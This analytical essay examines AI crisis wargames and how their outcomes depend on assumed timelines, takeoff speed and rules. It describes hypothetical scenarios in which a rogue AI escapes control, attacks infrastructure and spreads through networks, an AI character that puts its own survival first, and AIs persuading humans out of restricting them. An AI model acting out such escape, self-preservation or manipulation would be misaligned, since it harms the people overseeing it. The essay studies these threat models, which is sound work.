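# How far the results of AI crisis games depend on the assumptions built into them

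## What is an AI crisis game, and what is settled before anyone plays?

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system, and respond to an imagined emergency caused by advanced AI. The emergency might be a race between the United States and China to build the most powerful system, a cyberattack that nobody can trace, or an AI that has escaped its makers' control. The method comes from wargames, which Prussian officers developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy, and business, medicine and politics later took up role-play too (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*).

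Avin and colleagues also explain why role-play might suit AI. Role-play works best where the outcome depends on several parties reacting to each other, where nobody can list the options in advance, and where large changes are likely. In experiments they cite, both experts and novices did badly at predicting how a real conflict would go when they imagined themselves as each party. Groups who acted out the parties came much closer to the decisions the real parties had made.

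That is decent evidence about how people in conflict behave, but not about how a technology that nobody has built yet would behave. A crisis game has to represent both. Players can decide what the presidents and chief executives do, but someone else has to decide how capable the AI is, how fast it improves and whether it is safe. Designers make most of those decisions before play begins.

### One turn, step by step

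Suppose ten people play in teams in an invented game whose story begins in 2027. The facilitator, who leads the session and narrates events, tells them that an American company has an AI that now does much of its research, and that Chinese intelligence has noticed. The teams talk for twenty minutes, first within each team and then with each other. Each team then writes down what it will do. The US government offers the company money and guards. The Chinese government orders a secret attempt to steal the system. The company puts nearly all its researchers on a stronger version and a handful on making it safe.

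The facilitator then decides whether the theft succeeds by comparing the two sides' strength in cyber operations and rolling a die. This time the facilitator announces that it succeeded, so two countries hold the same system when the next turn starts.

Game designers call that deciding step adjudication. It can rely on rules, dice, the facilitator's judgement or a computer. A run is one group playing a game once. A premise is anything about the game world that designers fix before play, or that a rule decides in place of the players. In the invented turn, the players chose the theft, but the premises included that an AI would be doing research by 2027 and that a die would decide the outcome of a theft.

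Three premises come up so often that they need names:

- The timeline is the set of dates at which AI reaches given levels of ability.
- Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
- A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a game needs some way of settling whether its AI is misaligned.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game that twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. The US team chose to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator, rather than the players, supplied the premise that the export ban made an invasion more likely.

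### Three ways to build a game

Most of the evidence in this field comes from three families of games, which differ a good deal in how much is settled before play begins.

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as free-form role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. In the early runs, players chose their own roles and tried any action they could think of, so the results depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". The designers later added structure. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version most players have played, in which four teams represent the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

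Each turn, a team takes up to two "policy actions", which can be anything the players can describe, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

The research projects are arranged in a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The tree has four levels and two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in ever more complex environments. The top level is "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, as well as a budget. A shared score for global stability starts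 at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. New AI products bring "concerns", harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to contain. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final check, usually a dice roll, determines whether it is safe. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

Three facilitators ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report come from the facilitators' recollections, which a fourth author helped them collect and sort. Written forms completed just after play cover only 17 of the games. All three facilitators helped design the game, and they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The core rules hardly changed over the period.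 So the 43 games are good evidence of how different groups behave under one set of premises, but weak evidence of what would happen under a different set.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one player acts as the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played that role in one run, describes about a dozen players in a conference room. Their roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole AI safety field. Each round lasted 30 minutes and simulated a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace set by the forecast.

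Adler played an AI character whose starting values were set by a dice roll. Those values put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, and Adler decided how it would act on them. The designers of a game can give the AI any ability they like, but the player has to devise its plans. Adler points out that the character soon becomes a superintelligence and the player does not, so its plans are probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

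RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a much tighter format called "Day After". A session lasts two hours, with 10 to 16 people and no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a version in which the players sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario, Robot Insurgency, opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. The players discuss options prepared by a fictional staff and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

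RAND writes that second turn before the first begins, so a group that wants to threaten Beijing and a group that wants to unplug data centres will get essentially the same news a week later. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, but the crisis does not change in response to what a group has just recommended. A run therefore cannot show whether a recommendation would have worked, or how the crisis would end.

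The game's results are what the participants say. Smith and colleagues collect the questions that participants' judgements depended on, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they wanted ready. Across the four runs, participants kept returning to who had attacked. They thought an attack by China called for military mobilisation and an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they did not see how the United States could do both. Readers can learn something from this about how officials reason, but nothing about how a rogue AI behaves.

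RAND calls these sessions tabletop exercises, a loose term for games in which people talk through a scenario around a table. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reserve the term for mid-sized games in which a facilitator usually decides the results of players' actions. They call smaller games "decision games". These last an hour or two, and players respond to prompts and questions with decisions that feed discussion but need not change the story. The largest games are wargames, which run for days and can take a year to plan. Under these definitions, the RAND format is closer to a decision game.

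### What the designers fix

The premises of all three families fall into three kinds: the starting situation, the rules by which the world changes, and the conditions that end or win the game.

The starting situation covers the date, the state of the technology, world politics and who gets to play. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. Who gets to play can matter as much as the date. In early free-form runs of Intelligence Rising, players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had few moves and little effect, which is one reason the designers give for having so few teams. But this leaves start-ups without a team, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that start-ups went on to lead much of the most innovative work. Their game follows the tech giants and brings start-ups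 in only as outside shocks. They had picked Microsoft as a team mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI.

The rules of change determine how the game world develops between one set of choices and the next. Some are written down, such as the rule in Intelligence Rising that a US election takes place every two turns, or four years of game time, and is decided by a dice roll that allows for factors like unemployment and foreign interference. Others are left to the facilitator's judgment. Facilitators of the same game differed over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI was safe. These rulings aren't fixed before play, but it makes sense to count them with the rules because the facilitator makes them, rather than the players, and bases them on beliefs held before the game. TIME describes the designers' view of AI, that it will be immensely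 powerful within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous, as "baked into the game's rules".

End and win conditions affect play from the start, even though they apply last, because players choose their moves with them in mind. In Intelligence Rising, each team has its own victory conditions, and all the teams share some ways to lose. Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say is why states so often try to accumulate them. An arms build-up in such a game therefore partly reflects the scoring as well as how players think states behave.

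| Game | Starting situation | Rules of change | End or win conditions | Left to the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Four teams, their resources, stability at 7 of 10 | Technology tree, dice, pre-written "concerns", facilitator's rulings | Team victories, shared losses, final safety check | Policy actions, research spending, secrecy, deals |
| AI Futures Project exercise | Roles and the early state of AI | Pace of AI from *AI 2027*, dice for the AI's values, facilitator's guidance | Goals for each character, no set ending | What every character does, the AI included |
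| RAND "Day After" | A near-future crisis, today's politics, committee roles | A second turn written in advance | Two hours, no winner | Diagnosis, recommendations, wishes for new capabilities and plans |

### Who plays, and for what

RAND has run the most AI crisis games on record. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) has run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The detailed reports cover far fewer. Smith and colleagues describe four runs, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, describes six. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation at a Washington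 symposium in April 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race, though the details remain classified.

RAND wants its exercises to show what the US government should prepare. The AI Futures Project has used games to inform its forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create it, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. The game's 43 reported sessions were run for audiences including AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups. At least 39 sessions included some players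 who had expert knowledge of AI or were training to work in the field.

A game's purpose affects which premises its designer chooses. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris run, told TIME that players should leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Rapid AI progress suits that aim, and Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality.

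## When does a game only repeat its premises?

A sceptic could say that players who leave Intelligence Rising with a sense of how fast things can go wrong have only absorbed the designers' assumptions.

The complaint contains two claims. One is that a game's results depend on its premises, which is true of any game and any model. The stronger claim is that the results contain nothing except the premises, so the players might as well have stayed at home. Sometimes that is right, and a little notation helps to see when:

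Y = f(P, D, C)

Y is the result of interest, such as whether a war broke out. P stands for the premises, including the rules and the beliefs on which the facilitator bases rulings. D stands for the players' decisions and C for chance, usually dice. The function f represents playing the game turn by turn. Together, P, D and C determine Y.

Whether a game only repeats its premises depends on which question it is being used to answer, because a single run can answer many. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the premises determine what players learn in the second turn, but not what they recommend.

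### Settled, conditional and robust results

Suppose we keep P fixed and let different groups make different decisions, then change P and let them play again. Y can behave in three ways:

- The premises settle Y whatever the players do. (Invented example: a rule makes every AI escape on turn four, and ten groups out of ten report an escape.)
- Y depends on the players' decisions, but only under these premises. (Invented example: where an AI is easy to steal, groups that guard their labs avoid a war and careless groups don't, but where theft is impossible nobody has a war.)
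- Y comes out much the same under many different premises. (Invented example: whether AI improves slowly or quickly, nearly every US team loses a turn finding out who can order a data centre to shut down.)

The escape on turn four is the only result that simply repeats a premise, because the designers could have reported it before anyone played. A rule can do the same thing less visibly by fixing the odds. If a die gives advanced AI a one-in-three chance of being safe, and nothing the players do changes those odds, the AI will be safe in about ten out of thirty runs. Reporting that "AI turned out safe in a third of our games" would only restate the odds the designers chose.

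In the example of the stolen AI, the players' choices determined whether there was war or peace. This is a conditional finding, a result stated together with the premises that produced it. It is sound as long as it includes the condition "where an AI is easy to steal", but that condition is easy to leave out.

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a large game from 2000 at the US Naval War College, where Rubel chaired the wargaming department. American commanders had to act very fast at the start of a war to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. The commanders struck first and won a crushing victory, and the official assessment praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the simulated leadership was so unrealistic that it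 invalidated the assessment. At most, the game supported the claim that fast command wins if political leaders approve attacks almost at once.

The conditions set for a game can also become outdated. In 1962 RAND played a game called SAFE six times. Players planned ten years of American and Soviet forces, based on the policies, budgets and intelligence they were given. In *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared those plans with what the two countries built. Where they differed, the main reasons included policy changes and technologies that nobody had foreseen. RAND had played SAFE for orientation rather than forecasting, so these differences did not make the game a failure. But anyone who later relied on the plans without remembering the conditions behind them would have been misled.

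A game's results are more credible if they hold when its premises change. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes American games about Vietnam in the 1960s whose findings stayed remarkably consistent although the situation, the players and the design all changed. Even the first, in 1962, pointed to a long war of attrition. The example is attractive because we now know how the war went. But agreement between games can only rule out dependence on the premises that varied, not on a premise that every game shared.

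Rubel is wary of counting repeated results. In Rubel's hypothetical example, a certain type of ship sinks in two different games. In one, the umpires were testing the ship's defences. In the other, they sank ships on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports. An analyst who combined the two results would learn little about the ship. Rubel also describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up. The organisation was mostly counting expert comments, and the same senior experts tended to attend game after game. The reported runs of Intelligence Rising need similar care, because they share facilitators and core rules.

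Premises also affect a game's results by changing what players decide. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares two Cold War games built at RAND in the mid-1950s, one by mathematicians and one by social scientists. Players used nuclear weapons repeatedly in the mathematicians' highly abstract game but never in the social scientists' more realistic one. The article attributes the difference to realism, which it says made players feel the weight of their choices. But the games also had different rules and players, so the comparison can't isolate realism as the cause. It still suggests that a finding like "leaders use nuclear weapons early" can depend on the game's style, which few people would think to list among its premises.

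### Circular arguments and ordinary assumptions

An argument is circular when someone uses a conclusion as evidence for the premise it came from. Suppose a designer who believes that advanced AI is hard to control writes a rule under which containment fails on five die rolls out of six. Containment then fails in most runs. If the designer cites those runs to show that advanced AI is hard to control, the games have added no evidence for the original opinion and have only made it look tested. Real cases can involve more steps and be harder to spot. *AI 2027* is a possible example, since it drew on games and now supplies the premises of one.

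A result that depends on its assumptions is far less of a problem than one that only repeats them. An engineer who calculates how much load a bridge can carry assumes that the steel has a certain strength. This is not circular, because someone has tested the steel separately and the engineer does not offer the calculation as proof that the steel is strong. Nobody has a separate test for many of the premises of AI crisis games, which makes the games' results uncertain but not circular.

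Lincoln Bloomfield, who organised political games for senior officials at MIT, said in 1984 that the "controlling prediction has already been made" when play starts, because the designer decides what situation the players face (quoted on the wargaming blog A Horse of Peas). Games could still indicate how that situation might develop, and why.

A game can sometimes provide evidence about its own premises, though more easily against them than for them. In one run of the RAND mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. That result is a good reason to distrust the rules. Players can also say that a premise is wrong. Garry Brewer, a Yale professor who wrote in the same 1984 journal issue as Bloomfield, counted this among the advantages of games over computer models, whose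 assumptions are written into code that people dislike changing. However, Rubel notes that players often "fight the scenario" as a hedge against losing, so an objection to a premise may just be an excuse.

### The argument inside RAND

RAND staff argued about this long before anyone played a game about AI. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts on crisis games through RAND's internal mail, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine reissued the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991).

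Levine was the critic, and the blog describes three of his worries. The first was that playing through a plausible scenario can make it feel probable, because it becomes more real to the players than the scenarios they did not play. The second was that games combine invented events ("ersatz history") with players who differ from the leaders they represent ("ersatz people"). Levine thought the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. The third was that people will mistake the results for evidence. Levine wrote that if a result looks like a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so ...".

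Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, replied that a game needs at least two groups making decisions, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Two such groups can misread each other, bluff, bargain and intimidate, but one person, or one team working together, can't produce a genuine misunderstanding. He also compared the designer to an artist who hides a face in a drawing and can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the drawing to someone else.

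Conversable Economist (2020) quotes a later version of Schelling's case, from a 1987 essay. Schelling argues that games can produce something ordinary analysis could not, because no analyst, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He sets aside the usual advantages of games, such as that they are absorbing and let people try out policies they would not want to propose seriously, because these don't establish that point.

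This is true, but by itself it only supports asking a second person, and a colleague who reads the designer's draft might do just as well. The argument about misunderstanding is a better reason to play, though it only applies to games with separate teams, such as Intelligence Rising. RAND's "Day After" sessions put everyone on one committee, so they are not games by Schelling's definition. They can still test how hard it is for players to work out a fact hidden from them. RAND's designers could not judge this for themselves in Robot Insurgency, because they already knew that AI agents had carried out the attack.

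Jones, who ran games at RAND for decades, answered the charge that games are ersatz history by arguing that a designer can take today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, since disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. Jones thought the method imperfect but knew of nothing better. This reply is weaker for AI, because people disagree about what tomorrow's equipment will be. Jones later advised setting scenarios between six months and two years ahead, so that the problems would not be too far from what players know. RAND's AI scenarios start within that range, but four turns of Intelligence Rising cover eight years.

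The role-play experiments that Avin and colleagues cite count against Levine's view of ersatz people. But those experiments used conflicts that had really happened, and the researchers could give the players the true facts.

Levine's worry about how people read results seems to me the one that nobody answered, and the players' reports support it. W. P. Davison, reflecting on the RAND social scientists' game, said that participants judged real foreign policy differently after playing. Whether they judged it better depended on premises that the game had not tested. PolicyEd, a policy education site, says that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played, and that organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. Jones came close to conceding the point in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), calling the findings of such games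 "suggestive only" and asking analysts to check them against knowledge of the real world.

### Rubel's two kinds of game

Rubel wants to keep using games, but wants rules for telling when they produce knowledge. Rubel calls what people learn from a game "indicative". It can point to possibilities and possible causes and effects, and someone then has to judge whether these carry over to the real world.

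How much an analyst can learn from a game's outcome depends on how the game is adjudicated. In a "rigidly assessed" game, fixed rules and tables turn moves into results. Nobody steers the game towards a particular outcome, so if the rules represent reality well, an analyst can start from the outcome and work back to the decisions that caused it. In a "freely assessed" game, umpires decide what happens, and their sponsors may need the story to reach a certain point by a certain time. If so, the umpires look at the players' latest moves and work out what must have happened between those moves and that point. In the formula, they have chosen Y first and filled in the rest to match. The players see the story respond to their moves, but the premises have already determined where it goes. Rubel thinks such games can still expose flaws in a plan, but cannot show who would win.

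Most AI crisis games are closer to free assessment. Even Intelligence Rising, which has dice and a technology tree, leaves much to the facilitator's rulings. Rubel argues that sessions that record only what participants said are not war games and that their results deserve less weight. RAND's "Day After" reports fit that description.

Chance can still shape the outcome of a game with fixed rules. In a class at the Naval War College, a small fleet needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit. It hit five times in a row and battered a much larger fleet. The probability of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. Such a fluke would hardly matter across a thousand runs, but most groups play a game once, and the players make every later decision in response to the fluke.

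Some of what people learn from a game barely depends on its premises. During one exercise, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they had to formally request federal help in a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. This fact about American government would have been true even if the imagined disaster had been absurd. Players in an AI crisis game could learn similar facts about who has authority over what.

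### How far a game can surprise its designer

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that a designer can still learn from a game whose premises may settle a great deal. The rules of chess settle which positions are winning, yet people have spent centuries finding out which ones those are. Similarly, a designer who writes twenty rules about budgets, chips and political stability does not automatically know what they will produce together. Jones imagines a game about a dispute between two South American countries in which politics, economics and military limits interact in a way that no specialist had foreseen. Players also make moves that the designer never considered, as Schelling points out. Emergent findings are results that come from such choices by players and that the premises alone did not settle.

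These two sources of surprise require conflicting design choices. Tracing what follows from a set of rules requires keeping the rules fixed, but allowing unforeseen moves requires loosening them, because a rule only covers moves that its author provided for. Jones notes that traditional war games make players express their moves in a form that suits the method of assessment, while free-form games let them write whatever they like.

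When a player does something that no rule covers, somebody has to decide what it achieves, so the result depends partly on that person's judgment. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American military game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank or crippled many of the US fleet's major ships. According to OpAnalytics, the umpire "re-floated" them, and Van Riper resigned in protest at being denied free play.

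Jones's advice to umpires makes surprising outcomes even less likely. Jones says umpires should resolve uncertainties by plausibility and the purpose of the study, and avoid leaving them to chance. Jones adds that players are more likely to find a development plausible if they have already considered it, so an umpire who follows this advice will tend to give players the futures they expect.

So an unforeseen move is good evidence that a person could think of it, but much weaker evidence that it would work. Learning that someone could think of a move can be valuable on its own. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires revived a carrier that American bombers had sunk in their planning game, and historians have mocked them for it. Rubel defends the umpires, because the dice had produced a very improbable hit. In Rubel's account, the worse mistake concerned a question raised during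 the game: what if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking Midway? That question deserved attention whatever the dice had shown, but the planners seem to have ignored it, and the Americans went on to carry out that ambush.

A surprising result doesn't show whether the game's premises are true. Players might be surprised to find that sharing research early prevents a war. But if the game assumed that AI takes three years to go from human ability to far beyond it, and in reality it takes three months, their finding may not hold in the real world.

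## How do assumed timelines and takeoff speed limit what players can do?

The length of a takeoff, such as three years or three months, matters so much in a game because it changes how many decisions players can make. After the first warning that an AI is becoming dangerous, they can act only in the rounds left before it becomes unstoppable.

Let T be the game time between the warning and the point of no return, and r the game time that one round covers. The number of rounds players get, rounded down, is

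N = T / r

Players can finish a plan whose steps must happen one after another only if the number of rounds it needs, k, is no larger than the number available, N. Their slack, N − k, is the number of rounds they can waste and still finish in time.

If a hypothetical game with three-month rounds starts nine months before superintelligence, players get three rounds. If it starts 36 months before, they get twelve. In either case, the United States and China need one round to negotiate a treaty limiting AI, one to ratify it and one to verify that each side is complying. In the shorter game, they must start talks in the first round, when players are still finding out what everyone wants. In the longer game, they can ignore the idea for nine rounds and still have a working treaty in time.

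Suppose that each step has an even chance of succeeding in any given round, and that players can try again after a failure. In the nine-month game, every step must succeed the first time, which happens in one game out of eight. In the 36-month game, players need any three successes in twelve attempts, which happens about 98% of the time. The players are equally willing to sign a treaty in both games. Most groups in the nine-month game fail because they run out of rounds, but someone who watched only those games might conclude that great powers can't agree about AI. At least one real run, called "Optimal China", began nine months before superintelligence.

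The example also assumes that ratifying a treaty takes one round. If the designer switches to one-month rounds but still allows one step per round, players get nine rounds in nine months and the treaty has six rounds of slack. This change assumes the US Senate can act three times faster, without changing anything about the AI.

A late timeline doesn't guarantee that players have much time. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, players who start in 2030 have time to train inspectors or build chip factories. But if play starts with the first alarming incident, in mid-2039, and takeoff lasts nine months from there, they get only three rounds.

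A group ran into this problem in November 2024 when it played an exercise by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. In the game, takeoff happened in 2026. The player who represented OpenAI took safety concerns to the US president, but the person playing the president was busy with geopolitics and never replied. The players agreed on a pause by the end, but it was too loose to work at that stage. Players with rounds to spare can raise a concern again or tighten a weak agreement, though one account of one run can't show that a slower game would have gone better.

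### The pace each game sets

The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to challenge players' expectations, so they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates. The fast pace also kept the geopolitics familiar, whereas a game in which advanced AI arrived in 2050 would require someone to invent that year's governments and alliances.

The designers later judged that the faster pace was "surprisingly more accurate". This counts only slightly in the game's favour. They had chosen the pace for teaching and convenience, so its accuracy was partly luck. They were also able to compare only the lower levels of the technology tree with real events, but the steps near the top matter most for takeoff speed.

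Although AI advances quickly in Intelligence Rising, players make few decisions. Each turn covers two years, so a team with two policy actions per turn gets at most eight in a four-turn game. If a rival makes a breakthrough three months into a turn, nobody can respond for another 21 months of game time.

RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead for a different reason. Smith and colleagues explain that the designers wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon, rather than in the distant future, because AI is improving so quickly. The short horizon lets participants rely on what they already know about agencies, allies and networks. But RAND also tells them to assume that known vulnerabilities will be about as bad as they are today. In Robot Insurgency, this means the attacking AI is far more capable than today's systems while the defenders' networks have hardly improved. Many participants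 thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, and this premise must account for some of their pessimism.

Only a week of game time passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. Participants wanted ways to trace an attack, shut down selected machines and analyse an unfamiliar AI, none of which a government could build in a week. They concluded that the United States should develop these capabilities before a crisis, but with only a week between turns they could have concluded little else. Their choice of capabilities is more informative, because the gap did not determine what they would ask for. In some runs, RAND also asks participants to "backcast", or work out what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis, which lets them consider measures that would take longer than the scenario allows.

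The AI Futures Project's exercise follows the pace of *AI 2027*, in which AI that can improve itself leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Adler says the purpose is to explore what happens if AI develops that quickly, so that players can handle it better if it does. Each round covers a few months, so players make decisions far more often than in Intelligence Rising. But they have only half an hour per round, while a real government would have months of work by thousands of staff. Players can also order something in one sentence that would take a real agency most of those months to carry out. It is unclear which distortion is larger, so a hasty decision in this exercise could come from the fast takeoff or from the half-hour rounds.

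### The order in which abilities arrive

Two games with the same number of rounds can give players very different amounts of control, because AI does not acquire all its abilities at once. The player who represented OpenAI in the 2024 run thought afterward that assumptions about the technology had a big effect on play, especially assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appear.

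Suppose an AI gains one new ability in each of four rounds: hacking, persuasion, AI research and running factories. If persuasion comes last, the human players have three rounds to investigate the AI, argue about it and restrict it before it can talk them out of doing so. If persuasion comes first, the AI can influence every decision in the game, including whether to trust it. Both games have four rounds and the same four abilities, but people decide freely for three rounds in the first and none in the second.

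The player who represented OpenAI also gave a reason why persuasion may matter less than this. That player thought the human players would all delegate to the AIs anyway, as long as the AIs seemed helpful and aligned, because anyone who refused would lose to a rival who delegated. If competition is strong enough, then, people may hand over control regardless of the order in which AIs gain abilities.

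In Intelligence Rising, the technology tree sets the order in which capabilities arrive. The Robot Insurgency scenario gives the attacking AI its abilities before defenders have comparable ones. A designer could get different results from either game by changing only the order and keeping the dates the same.

There is now some evidence about when in takeoff AI becomes better than humans at persuasion. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans, both on policy questions and on donations to charity. Humans could match them only when the researchers put artificial limits on the AI. AI therefore overtook people at this kind of persuasion before it could replace the researchers who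 build it, so a game that saves superhuman persuasion for the last stage of takeoff now looks out of date. But persuading a president to give up control of an army is much harder than persuading someone to give more to charity, so a designer has to decide separately when AI can do that.

### Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants have to judge the pace of AI for themselves. They start with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that it claims is AGI, and asks the US government for support.

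In Two Moonshots, the 12-month deadline is China's goal and the threshold is the company's claim, so participants could doubt both. A player who thinks *AI 2027* is too fast could argue that China would miss its deadline and recommend waiting. In the AI Futures exercise, the same player has to accept the pace of *AI 2027*.

Across the six runs, Predd and colleagues found that recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. To some people the term means AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, while others stress an ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. On hearing the company's announcement, an official using the first meaning might think the government still had years to adapt, while a colleague using the second might think it had weeks.

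Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this question also affected how seriously they took options that might speed up American AI but make relations between the United States and China less stable. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American development, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

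Participants often recommended more investment in AI companies and looser energy regulation. Both can help in a race that lasts several years, but a power station approved today may do little in a race that ends in 12 months. So the same recommendation could be sensible or nearly useless depending on how long the race would last, which nobody in the room knew.

Rich Girven of RAND lists the ability to "act on compressed timescales" among the needs that came up across the six runs. The scenario did much to produce that result by including a 12-month deadline in the first turn and a claim of success in the second. The disagreements among participants are more informative because everyone had the same briefing. Differences in the scenario therefore can't explain why some wanted to race and others to negotiate. If real officials disagree as widely about how much time they have, they could spend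 the opening weeks of a real crisis arguing about it. The exercise can't show who was right about the timeline, because it ends before China meets or misses its deadline.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of pace. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

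These rates show how much AI would change during the stretches of game time in which players can't act:

| Game | Time in which players cannot act | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project exercise | A few months between decisions (here, 3) | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| RAND "Day After" | 12 to 18 months before play starts | 10- to 32-fold | 3- to 6-fold |
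| Intelligence Rising | 2 years between decisions | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |

At the recent rate of AI progress, RAND's instruction to assume that technology has not changed much is hard to defend, even over a year. In Intelligence Rising, a team that commits to its policies has no chance to react for two years. Over that time, models could go from doing tasks that take a person 27 hours to doing tasks that take more than a year of full-time work.

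*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date at which AI reaches any given level by a little over four months, more than one three-month round.

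Even a perfectly measured doubling time would not determine takeoff speed. AI that doubles its horizon every 3.6 months indefinitely is improving very quickly, but at a steady rate. The fastest takeoffs require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings, however many, is then less than

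3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each doubling takes 40% less time than the one before, the limit is 3.6 / (1 − 0.6), or nine months. No real technology doubles forever, so these figures are not forecasts. But they match the two games in the treaty example, so the difference between ample slack and none could result from how much each improvement speeds up the next.

The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 fits a takeoff that feeds on itself, but it also fits a single jump caused by better training methods. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR mainly found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice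 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which they would most need to choose between a nine-month takeoff and a 36-month one.

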